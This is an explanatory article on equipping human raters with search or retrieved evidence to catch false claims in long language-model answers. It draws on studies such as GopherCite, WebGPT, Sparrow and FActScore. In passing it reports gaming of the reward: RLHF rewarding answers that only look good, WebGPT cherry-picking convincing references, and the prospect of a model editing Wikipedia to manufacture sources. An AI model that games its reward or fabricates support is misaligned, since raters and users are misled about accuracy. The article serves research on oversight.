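# Search and Retrieval Access for Human Raters Who Fact-Check Long Model Answers

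## Why false claims in long answers escape raters

Companies that build language models pay people to judge what the models write. Some raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, while others score each answer. Developers use these judgements to measure and train models. Judging a sentence or two is manageable, but it is much harder to judge a page of fluent prose about a disease or a treaty when it contains dozens of factual statements and the rater knows little about the subject. An obvious way to help is to give raters a search engine or a set of passages already retrieved. Whether this is a good solution depends on whether raters with search catch more false statements, and whether search also leads them to approve plausible statements that no reliable source supports because they found a page that seemed to agree.

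A *rater* is a person whom a company pays to judge a model's answers, either to train the model or to evaluate it. A *claim* is a short statement of one piece of information that a person can check separately. "The Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, opened in 1890" contains three claims: that the bridge carries a railway, that it is in Scotland and that it opened in 1890. A *buried error* is a false claim in an answer that is otherwise mostly correct, such as an opening year of 1887 in a long, well-written answer about the bridge. *Evidence* is text from outside the answer that bears on whether a claim is true. A claim is *supported* when the evidence the rater consulted backs it, so a false claim can be supported if, for example, the rater consults a tourist page that gives the year as 1887.

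A *verdict* is the label that a rater gives to a claim or sentence. In experiments at Google DeepMind for *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters choose between "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" and "doesn't require attribution". To score the raters, researchers need a verdict that they treat as correct, called the *reference label* (or "gold label" in many papers). Jain and colleagues took theirs from raters whose work they considered high-quality, so these reference labels are also human judgements and can be wrong.

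### How a missed error earns a reward

The usual way of turning ratings into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of answers. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices: given a question and an answer, it outputs a single number $r$. In the standard set-up the predicted probability that raters prefer answer B to answer A is

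$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}},$$

and the developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. After that they train the language model to write answers that score a high $r$. The reward model stands in for the raters at this stage, over far more answers than people could read. Some developers use a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons directly. It depends on the raters just as much.

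The rater's own check is the only step in this loop that compares an answer with the facts. Suppose answers A and B are identical except that B adds one false detail, stated confidently. A rater who spots the error picks A, but one who misses it sees a slightly richer answer and may well pick B. If B wins 60% of the comparisons, the fitted difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in B's favour, and training pushes the language model towards such details. The recorded choices look exactly as they would if the detail had been true and the raters had liked it for good reason. Jain and colleagues warn more generally that once people can no longer judge outputs reliably, their feedback may reward answers that only look good, including misleading ones. How much damage this does over a training run depends on how the developer computes the reward.

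### Confident wording lowers the error count

If raters missed errors equally often in all kinds of answers, the misses would mostly weaken the training signal. Uneven misses are worse because they push the model toward the kinds of answers whose errors raters overlook. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters' misses were very uneven.

Researchers recruited crowdworkers through Prolific, a site for hiring study participants, and had them read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. In a first experiment with 900 texts, one group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and a different group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request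 lowered it the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer who trains on overall scores gets only a weak signal about accuracy.

The same experiment also showed raters some texts under the wrong prompt. This should have made the texts irrelevant but no less accurate, and raters were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. They still reported more factual errors in the misplaced texts. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression of the whole text and then find errors to match it. The same habit would lead raters to miss a buried error when the text around it makes a good impression.

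The second experiment manipulated tone. Before each request, the researchers gave the model an instruction, hidden from raters, to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. This produced 1,500 texts. To estimate how many actually contained errors, the researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type. The shares of texts marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals, were as follows.

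| Tone that the hidden instruction asked for | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone grew more assertive, the crowdworkers found fewer errors even though the researchers found more. The crowdworkers found errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in cautious texts and less than a tenth of it in assertive ones.

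Some of this evidence should be discounted. The researchers concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, which probably explains part of the fall in the right-hand column but doesn't explain why the crowd marked those texts wrong more often. The models date from 2023 and newer ones make different mistakes, but the finding is mainly about readers.

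Some evidence suggests that models learn this bias in training. Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated strongly (0.68), and Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the two models differ in many ways besides RLHF.

The crowdworkers who marked errors already had access to search. The instructions in the paper's appendix asked them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they still reported errors at only about a fifth of the researchers' rate on ordinary texts. Lack of time may explain this. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the researchers put median earnings above £13 an hour. If that median held for this task, a typical rater spent under three minutes on a pair. In that time the rater had to read both texts, look for seven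 kinds of error in each and give an overall score, which left time for a search or two at most.

Comparisons of longer answers show the same weakness. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, generated pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. Three non-expert annotators judged which was better. They called 18% of the pairs ties and agreed with the reference label on 76.83% of the rest, so roughly 63 judgements in 100 favoured the answer without planted errors and 19 favoured the one with them. The researchers note that an annotator facing many factual statements can easily miss a single false one and judge by writing style instead. They suggest time limits and fatigue as a plausible cause but did not test this.

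### Seven checks out of thirty-five

How much does time matter by itself? Suppose an answer has 35 claims, a plausible number for a long one, and 3 of them are false. The rater has time to check 7, picks them at random and never makes a mistake in checking. Then 28 claims go unchecked. The chance that the first false claim is among those 28 is 28/35; given that, the chance for the second is 27/34, and for the third 26/33. So

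$$P(\text{all three escape}) = \frac{28 \times 27 \times 26}{35 \times 34 \times 33} \approx 0.50.$$

A rater who checks every selected claim correctly still finds no errors half the time in an answer that contains three. The chance of finding all three is about 0.5%. The rater would need 19 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one error, and 28 for an even chance of finding all three.

A rater without search who checks 7 claims from memory, and recognises a false one only half the time, misses all three errors about 73% of the time. With perfect search and the same 7 checks, that falls to 50%. But looking things up is slower than remembering them. If searching cuts the checks from 7 to 3, the rater misses all three errors about 76% of the time, which is slightly worse than with memory alone. Search helps the rater judge the claims they check, but it may also leave more claims unchecked.

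Real raters don't choose claims to check at random. They check the ones that look doubtful, which improves their odds of finding an error if doubtful-looking claims are more often false. The results on assertiveness are a reason not to count on this. A false claim in a long answer is hard to notice because it reads like the claims around it, and a rater who chooses claims by their tone could catch fewer errors than one who chooses at random.

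Seven checks is a reasonable number to assume. Jain and colleagues had 475 Prolific participants rate single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The participants could research online but had no AI assistance, and they averaged 25.2 sentences an hour, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that pace, 7 sentences take 17 minutes and 35 take 83. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, so the assumption of perfect checking is optimistic. These times convert only loosely to claims, because one sentence may contain several claims and one web page may be enough to check a whole paragraph.

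### The time and instructions that commercial raters get

Most public information about commercial rating comes from leaked documents and anonymous workers, and it covers particular projects at particular times. The clearest account of a time limit dates from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, a Popular Science article relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reported that workers sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task. For some answers, Google's guidelines called for a grade based on current knowledge or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." At the pace that Jain and colleagues measured, three minutes is enough to check one sentence. If a rater checks one sentence instead of seven, the chance that all three errors escape rises to 32 in 35, or 91%.

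In December 2024, Engadget reported in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* that Google had told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic that its raters should stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. Raters were instructed to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the rest. Google replied that the ratings cover style and format as well as content, and that in aggregate they help measure its systems but don't directly affect its algorithms. The ratings may therefore have been used more for evaluation than for training. Even so, a rater's score is poor evidence about the parts of an answer the rater didn't understand.

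More recent accounts suggest that time remains tight on at least some projects. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, who worked for a leading AI laboratory through a broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and tasks that ran over went unpaid. Hers is one account, but the complaint is common enough that the Communications Workers of America, a union with an obvious interest in the matter, gives time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics separate headings in its report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

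The fullest recent description of this work is Cox (2026), *Inside 'Project Lily'*, which draws on leaked documents about OpenAI. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of possible replies. They use a scale from one to seven, according to *Inside Project Lily* in International Business Times. An instruction guide lists accurate assistance among the marks of an excellent reply. Yet Tom's Hardware, in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, reports that these raters do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams probably do. This division of labour is sensible if those teams exist and their verdicts influence training. Otherwise, errors buried in an answer go unflagged because they are not obvious mistakes.

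OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to save time by pasting a whole answer into a chatbot and asking what is wrong with it. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several lost their jobs for using AI in the work. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times), and the rules forbid even Grammarly for contractors who audit others. One contractor with experience at several firms admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst, a problem that search tools would not solve.

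Better pay and longer tasks would help with the rest, but they would cost more. Tom's Hardware reports that Project Lily pays over $50 an hour. At $50 an hour and 2.4 minutes a check, verifying all 35 claims in one answer would cost about $70, and comparing two such answers would cost about $140.

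## Deciding what the rater certifies and who supplies the evidence

A developer can make checking less work for raters by giving them the evidence instead of sending them to look for it. The easiest source is the model itself, which can attach a quotation to every answer. The rater then only has to read the quotation and decide whether it backs the answer. But this verdict shows only that the quotation backs the answer, and a quotation can back a false claim.

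### What each verdict establishes

When the model supplies the quotations, the rater certifies only that a quoted passage agrees with the claim. An answer that dates the Forth Bridge to 1887 and quotes a tourist page with the same mistake therefore passes.

The developer could instead choose a *knowledge source*, a fixed body of text against which raters check every claim, as the evaluation method FActScore does with Wikipedia. A rater who looks up the bridge in Wikipedia finds 1890 and rejects the claim. The model doesn't influence which text the rater reads, and a second rater can repeat the check on the same text. However, the verdict only shows whether the claim agrees with the source, so it can be wrong where the source is wrong.

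The third option is to ask the rater whether the claim is accurate and let them search the open web. This verdict is closest to what the developer wants to know, but it is the hardest to reproduce because it depends on which pages the rater finds, which ones they trust and when they stop looking.

The options differ most when no evidence turns up. Suppose the answer adds that the bridge's first stationmaster kept bees. If the model's quotation doesn't mention bees, the rater marks the claim as unsupported, whether or not it is true. The rater does the same if Wikipedia doesn't mention them, but that may only reflect what its editors thought worth including. On the open web, finding nothing is some reason to suspect that the model invented the detail if the search was thorough, but hardly any if it lasted thirty seconds. Raters who search the web therefore need a label for "I found nothing"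 that is separate from "inaccurate", as in the scale that Jain and colleagues used. Without one, they have to guess, and they will probably accept a detail that sounds harmless.

### GopherCite: judging an answer by its own quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a system in which the model supplies evidence for its own answers. DeepMind built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The system sent the user's question to Google Search and passed text from the resulting pages to the model, which then wrote a short answer, a page title and a quotation from that page. Software constrained the quotation to match the page word for word. The "verified" in the paper's title refers to this mechanical check, which guarantees only that the quotation is real.

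Raters saw the answer, the quotation and the title of the quoted page, but not its web address. The researchers wanted raters to judge the evidence in isolation, so they told them to use only the information in the app, not Google. The instructions reproduced in the paper also told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, although for many questions the system quoted other sites.

Raters judged whether each answer was *Plausible* and whether it was *Supported*. An answer was Plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, and Supported if the evidence was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. A rater who knew that an answer was false was supposed to mark it as not supported, so the truth mattered only where the rater already knew it.

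Two examples from the paper show why the researchers needed both labels. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that made the same claim. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, because it didn't explain why. Asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite correctly answered Castleford. Raters marked this answer as plausible but not supported, because the quotation mentioned the team but not the county or the river.

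GopherCite's results were good for the time. Raters found the best version's answers both supported and plausible for 80% of 115 short factual questions, compared with 83.5% for reference answers that people had paired with a Wikipedia passage. The figure was 67% for 121 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GopherCite could also decline to answer when its reward model gave the best candidate a low score. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the figures for the rest rose to about 90% for the factual questions and 80% for the Reddit questions.

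Menick and colleagues then tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. One group of raters judged answers with their quotations, as before. In a separate task, raters saw the same answers without quotations, next to a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether each was true. Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible but only 22.4% truthful. At least 62% of the supported and plausible answers were therefore not judged truthful, a minimum that assumes every truthful answer was also supported. Plain Gopher, which gave no evidence, was truthful 31.0% of the time, partly because its answers avoided the question more often.

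TruthfulQA consists of trick questions, and the share would be far lower on ordinary ones, but the reasons behind the failures apply more widely. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation matches the answer, and raters' comments suggest that they knew the claim wasn't literally true. The researchers partly blame their training data. The instructions referred to truth, but the data did not cover metaphor, satire or fiction, so their quality checks never exposed this kind of error. They also describe a problem that better data would not fix. Probably no web page says that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something can find a quotation for the false answer but not for the true one.

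They list other ways a supported answer can mislead. The page may be unreliable. A quotation from one study may convince a rater who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. An answer may present one side of a live dispute as settled. Some true claims, however, cannot pass because no short quotation can back them. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", for example, a model would need every president's occupation.

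### What raters saw in WebGPT and Sparrow

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) came a few months earlier and gave raters more to do. It trained GPT-3 to search Bing, follow links and collect quotations in a text-only browser, then write a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Contractors read two answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well the evidence supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Contractors did not have to do their own research, which the team thought would be difficult and subjective.

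This took about ten minutes per comparison, and two contractors agreed on the preferred answer 73% of the time. For most of the project, the researchers required the full procedure in only a tenth of the comparisons. Training used only the final overall preference. The researchers also tried using the other ratings, but this did not make the reward model significantly more accurate. The contractors' judgements of individual claims influenced the model only by affecting which answer the contractor preferred.

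In a separate evaluation, Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. They removed WebGPT's citations, hired new contractors and asked them to use a search engine to check any claims that weren't obvious to them. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The researchers put more weight on a comparison in which both sides gave references, and WebGPT's answers beat those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. They argued that accuracy is hard to judge without references, and that even a rater with a search engine often needs expertise. They did not directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3 on these long answers, because contractors struggled to spot subtle inventions.

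DeepMind's Sparrow applied the same idea to conversation. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), raters chose between four possible replies. The model had written two of them after a Google search, and raters saw an extract of up to about 500 characters from a search result beside each of those. They judged whether the reply was plausible, which included "could be true", and whether the evidence convinced them it was correct. When the best version gave evidence with a reply, raters found the reply both plausible and supported 78% of the time.

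Sparrow's raters did not have to check anything against outside sources either. Some of the researchers did this for 100 other conversations, and judged about 80% of the replies true or mostly true. The 80% and 78% figures can't be combined to work out how many supported replies were false, because they come from different conversations and the 80% also covers replies without evidence.

### The model chooses the quotation

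In all three systems, the model selected the passages the rater saw. If it left out a page that contradicted its answer, the rater had no way of knowing. GopherCite's reward model had the same limitation, because the researchers gave it only the quotation to match what raters saw.

Selection makes this worse. For each question, GopherCite generated 16 or 64 candidate answers, each with a quotation, and showed the one the reward model scored highest. On the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, choosing the best of 16 raised the share of supported and plausible answers from 46% to 67%. Some of that gain probably came from better answers and some from more convincing quotations, and raters who see only the selected answer can't tell the two apart.

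A toy calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose a passage on the right topic convinces a rater 50% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false. If the model shows one passage at random, a "supported" verdict is ten times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it is good evidence of truth. Now let the model draw 16 passages and show the most convincing. For a false claim, the chance that at least one of them convinces the rater is

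$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56,$$

and for a true claim it is almost exactly 1. The verdict is now only 1.8 times as likely for a true claim. With 64 passages the chance for a false claim is 96%, and "supported" tells the developer next to nothing. Real passages overlap, so extra ones add less than this, and the calculation assumes that the reward model predicts raters perfectly. The direction holds, however, and reinforcement learning pushes the same way, since it rewards the model for whatever quotations raters accept.

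Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave WebGPT an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing. They saw early signs of this in its tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Glaese and colleagues, who had not blocked forums, report that Sparrow often found convincing search results for medical and financial answers and even for stereotypes. These examples don't measure how much training worsened the choice of evidence.

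Nakano and colleagues point out that a more capable model that can fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference instead of finding one. They add that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to discover it. WebGPT could only send searches and follow links, so it had no direct way to do this.

### What replaced these systems, and how well their citations hold up

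These three systems are now dated, and search has become a built-in feature of general-purpose models. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected cited answers from ten models by five providers, all through the providers' own search tools. The citations came in five formats, often as a marker in the text that points to a web page. A reader checking one may have to open the page and find the relevant passage, which GopherCite did for its raters.

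The first public generative search engines cited badly. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) describes a study in which Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat and had crowdworkers judge the answers. Citations fully supported only about half of the generated statements, and about three-quarters of the citations supported the statement they accompanied.

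The crowdworkers also rated how fluent and useful the answers seemed, and the most fluent and useful-seeming statements were less likely to be supported by their citations. Liu attributes this to the engines doing well when they copied from web pages and badly when they had to combine several. An answer assembled from copied sentences reads clumsily but stays close to its sources, while one the model composes freely reads better but may have little support from them. This is as unhelpful for raters as the finding that they overlook errors in assertive text, because here too better writing goes with weaker support.

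Citations seem to have improved since, though no study has repeated Liu's measurement on current models in a directly comparable way. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on identical search results. Some opened a page nearly every time, while others answered up to 76% of the questions from the short extracts on the results page. Answers based only on these extracts carried unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened pages and used their contents.

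In the same study, citations were much more often unfaithful when the answer was outdated. On questions whose answers change over time, 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 for current ones. This supports having raters check citations, since opening the cited page could have exposed most of the outdated answers. But the other 6 of the 33 citations were faithful. A rater who checked only whether the page supported the claim would have approved those answers, because the page was as outdated as the claim. The proportions for outdated answers are rough because they come from only 33 cases.

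### Whether people prefer answers with more citations

Checking a citation takes effort, and people may simply take its presence as a good sign. *Search Arena* (2025) tested this with users' preferences among answers from search-augmented models. It sorted pairs of claims and citations by whether the source supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it, then estimated how the number of each kind affected users' preferences. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an irrelevant citation helped an answer almost as much as a supporting one. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, so users did not reliably penalize them. Many of the irrelevant citations are easy to miss because they were close to the topic or the claim strayed only slightly from what the source contained.

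A model trained on preferences like these would learn that a loosely related link gets nearly the same reward as a proper source, and such a link is much easier to find.

Experts do not show the same taste for more citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. They measured the diversity of an answer's citations as

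$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites one paper ten times scores 0, and one that cites four papers once each scores 2. With length and content held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning. The same increase in the total number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance.

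A smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training showed the same pattern with larger effects. These annotators also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation. A reader can spot such a mismatch without opening any sources. Hou and colleagues did not test whether the citations supported the text, and they stress that their results are correlations, so the experts may have rewarded good sourcing or disliked clutter.

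I would not treat either result as settling how paid raters behave, since users of a free service have little reason to check links and scientists judging their own field are unusually well equipped to check them. In both cases, a developer who asks only "Which answer is better?" cannot tell whether a rater opened the citations, so the instructions should ask separately whether the citations support the answer.

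### Choosing between the options

A developer can also combine the methods by having raters judge support from the model's quotations for every answer, then check a random sample of the supported claims on the open web. If 5 claims in a sample of 100 are false, the share of all supported claims that are false is probably between about 2% and 11%. Checking 100 claims costs around $200 at 2.4 minutes a claim and $50 an hour. This won't catch false claims outside the sample, but the developer can repeat the check during training to see whether the rate is rising.

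| What the rater certifies | If the rater finds no evidence | Error it lets through | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own quotations support the claim | Unsupported, even if the claim is true | False claims with a mistaken, outdated or one-sided quotation | Testing whether a model reports its sources faithfully; rating in bulk when someone else checks the truth |
| A fixed knowledge source supports the claim | Unsupported, perhaps only because the source has a gap | Mistakes that the source shares | Subjects that the source covers well; repeated comparisons between models |
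| The claim is accurate, judging by the open web | Needs a label separate from "inaccurate" | False claims that a poor page confirms or a hurried rater waves through | Recent, obscure or high-stakes claims, when raters have time and some expertise |
| The model's quotations support the claim, with web checks on a sample | Unsupported in the main task; a separate label in the sample | False claims outside the sample, at a rate the developer can estimate | Large-scale training with a limited budget for research |

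## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

Before a rater can check an answer claim by claim, someone has to decide where each claim begins and ends. A single sentence may give a profession, two dates and a reason, and get all but one of them right. A rater who can give the sentence only one verdict must either call it "inaccurate", which discards the correct details, or "mostly accurate", which lets the false one through. Splitting the sentence isolates the error, but a careless split may drop the word that made a statement true or false, and any split separates statements, so the rater may miss an error in how they are connected.

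### How FActScore turns a biography into a number

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The researchers chose biographies because these consist largely of specific, checkable statements, and Wikipedia covers people fairly well. The human version of the method has four steps.

1. The researchers sampled 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world.
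2. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each person and set refusals aside. Only PerplexityAI could search the web.
3. InstructGPT proposed a list of claims for each sentence, and annotators corrected it. They split the model's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model more often cut too finely than too coarsely.
4. Other annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience, looked up each claim in English Wikipedia and labelled it Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant.

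The instructions required annotators to ignore their own knowledge and all sources except Wikipedia, so a claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention is Not-supported. The Irrelevant label covers claims that have nothing to do with the person or that depend on an earlier mistake. For example, if a biography wrongly puts an actress in a television series, the claim that the series is a TV show is Irrelevant, even though it is true.

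For an answer with a list of claims $A$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is the share of claims that the source supports:

$$f = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of $f$ over the questions it answered. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

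- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- Every claim matters equally.
- The passages in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. The answers averaged between 26 and 41 claims, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
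| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

The agreement figures come from the tenth of the data that two people labelled. Agreement was lowest on the most accurate system, which suggests that raters may not find better models easier to judge.

PerplexityAI's score looks low for a system that could have copied Wikipedia. Much of the shortfall comes from claims labeled Irrelevant, which stay in the denominator. Excluding them would raise its score to about 85% and ChatGPT's to about 65%. A developer who adopts the formula should decide whether irrelevant claims ought to count as factual failures.

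Labelling cost about $4 per answer. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so $4 paid for 10 to 16 minutes, or roughly 15 to 35 seconds per claim. Jain and colleagues' raters, who searched the open web, took 2.4 minutes per sentence. The comparison is loose, but a fixed source is plainly quicker to use when raters can check many claims against one page.

Claims about obscure people were much less likely to be correct. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known, and PerplexityAI's fell by half despite its access to search. Claims late in an answer were also less likely to be correct than early ones. Min and colleagues suggested that this is because basic facts about a person appear more often in training data and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

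Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the second explanation on GPT-4o. They made the first sentence of a biography false and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, but it did not fall across the later sentences as a whole. They conclude that the model exhausts the facts it can state reliably. By their automatic measure, 94.5% of the claims were correct in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500. A rater who starts at the top and runs out of time therefore leaves the less reliable part unchecked.

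### Errors that one sentence exposes and errors that take a whole page

Min and colleagues looked closely at 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked Not-supported.

| Why the claim was marked Not-supported | Cases out of 30 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence contradicts its wording | 10 | A baseball pitcher was "of the Year"; Wikipedia has "of the Week" |
| One sentence contradicts its meaning | 3 | A film was "successful"; Wikipedia calls it a commercial failure |
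| The whole page lacks something it should mention | 7 | An actress appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934) |
| The claim is subjective | 5 | An actor's achievements will prove "heroic" |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 | Little information about the person is available |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 1 | A film won its director one award, or several |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | The supporting text was on another page |

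The pitcher claim is easy to check once a rater finds the right sentence, though a hurried rater could miss the one word that differs. The *Cleopatra* claim takes more work because no sentence says that Julia Faye wasn't in the film. The annotator had to establish that her page doesn't mention the film and that the film's page doesn't mention her. A rater short of time could instead accept the claim because she was a film actress of that period. The annotators' mistakes were in the other direction, rejecting claims that were true. They rejected one about Zamfir Arbore, for example, because the evidence was on the page of a newspaper he had worked for.

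This sample can't show which errors are hardest to catch, because it contains only claims that annotators rejected and so leaves out the false ones they accepted.

The formula's assumption that verdicts are undisputed does not always hold. Of the cases where two annotators disagreed, about 70% were debatable on the merits and around 20% were plain mistakes. For example, it was debatable whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor, because his Wikipedia page had "(inventor)" in its title but someone else had invented the metal detector decades before he patented one. If this happens in biographies, where the researchers expected little room for argument, raters will surely disagree more about answers on economics or history.

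### Replacing the annotators with a program

To avoid paying $4 an answer, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text as before. For each claim, the program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, places them before the claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. One variant also hides each word of the claim in turn and calculates how well Wikipedia's text predicts that word. It accepts the claim only if it passes both tests.

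| Who judged the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with passages and the word test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without passages, ChatGPT accepted 90% of the claims in its own biographies, while people accepted 58%. Giving it passages removed most of that gap. The researchers report an error below 2 percentage points, but no single version stayed below that on all three systems. LLaMA with the word test came closest to the human ratings on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but its error on PerplexityAI was almost 10 points.

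The advertised error also compares averages, which can agree even when the individual verdicts don't. If 60 of an answer's 100 claims are true, an evaluator that accepts 15 false claims and rejects 15 true ones still reports the correct score of 60%, despite getting 30 verdicts wrong. Those mistakes hardly matter to a developer who only wants to rank models, but they matter a great deal to one who shows the verdicts to raters or rewards a model claim by claim.

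Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well each version identified unsupported claims, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. On ChatGPT's biographies, ChatGPT with passages scored 80 and LLaMA with the word test scored 71, although LLaMA's average was much closer to the human average. On PerplexityAI's more accurate biographies, the scores dropped to 66 and 53. Part of this drop occurs because F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer, but raters face the same condition when a long answer contains only a few buried errors.

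The researchers also examined 30 mistakes that ChatGPT made when given retrieved passages. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence either way. It is hard for a program to establish an absence like Julia Faye's from five passages.

Relying on one Wikipedia page also causes false rejections. Min and colleagues checked 30 claims about little-known people that had been marked unsupported against the whole web and found support for only 3. Zhao and colleagues got a worse result when they let annotators use the whole internet to check 786 claims. Automatic FActScore agreed with the annotators on just 70%, mainly because the evidence was often on another page. Later evaluators search the open web for this reason.

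The original program depends on commercial models and on LLaMA weights that are now hard to get. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilds it with open models, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the claims. This version ranked ten models in the same order as the original with ChatGPT, and its scores correlated with the original's at over 0.99. But it gave GPT-4 a score of 50.1, while the two original versions gave it 73.1 and 59.9. FActScores are therefore useful for comparing models only if the same evaluator scored them all.

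### Splitting a sentence by hand

Every claim in this sentence from a biography of the astronaut Michael Collins is true: "NASA selected him in 1963, and after serving as back-up pilot for Gemini 7 he flew on Gemini 10." Here is a careless split and a repaired one.

| Careless claim | What is wrong | Repaired claim |
|---|---|---|
| NASA selected him in 1963. | The rater can't tell who "him" is. | NASA selected Michael Collins as an astronaut in 1963. |
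| He served as pilot for Gemini 7. | Without "back-up", a true statement becomes false. | Michael Collins was the back-up pilot for Gemini 7. |
| He flew on the mission. | There are two missions in the sentence. | Michael Collins flew on Gemini 10. |
| He flew on Gemini 10 because of his work on Gemini 7. | The sentence gives an order of events, not a cause. | Michael Collins was back-up pilot for Gemini 7 before he flew on Gemini 10. |

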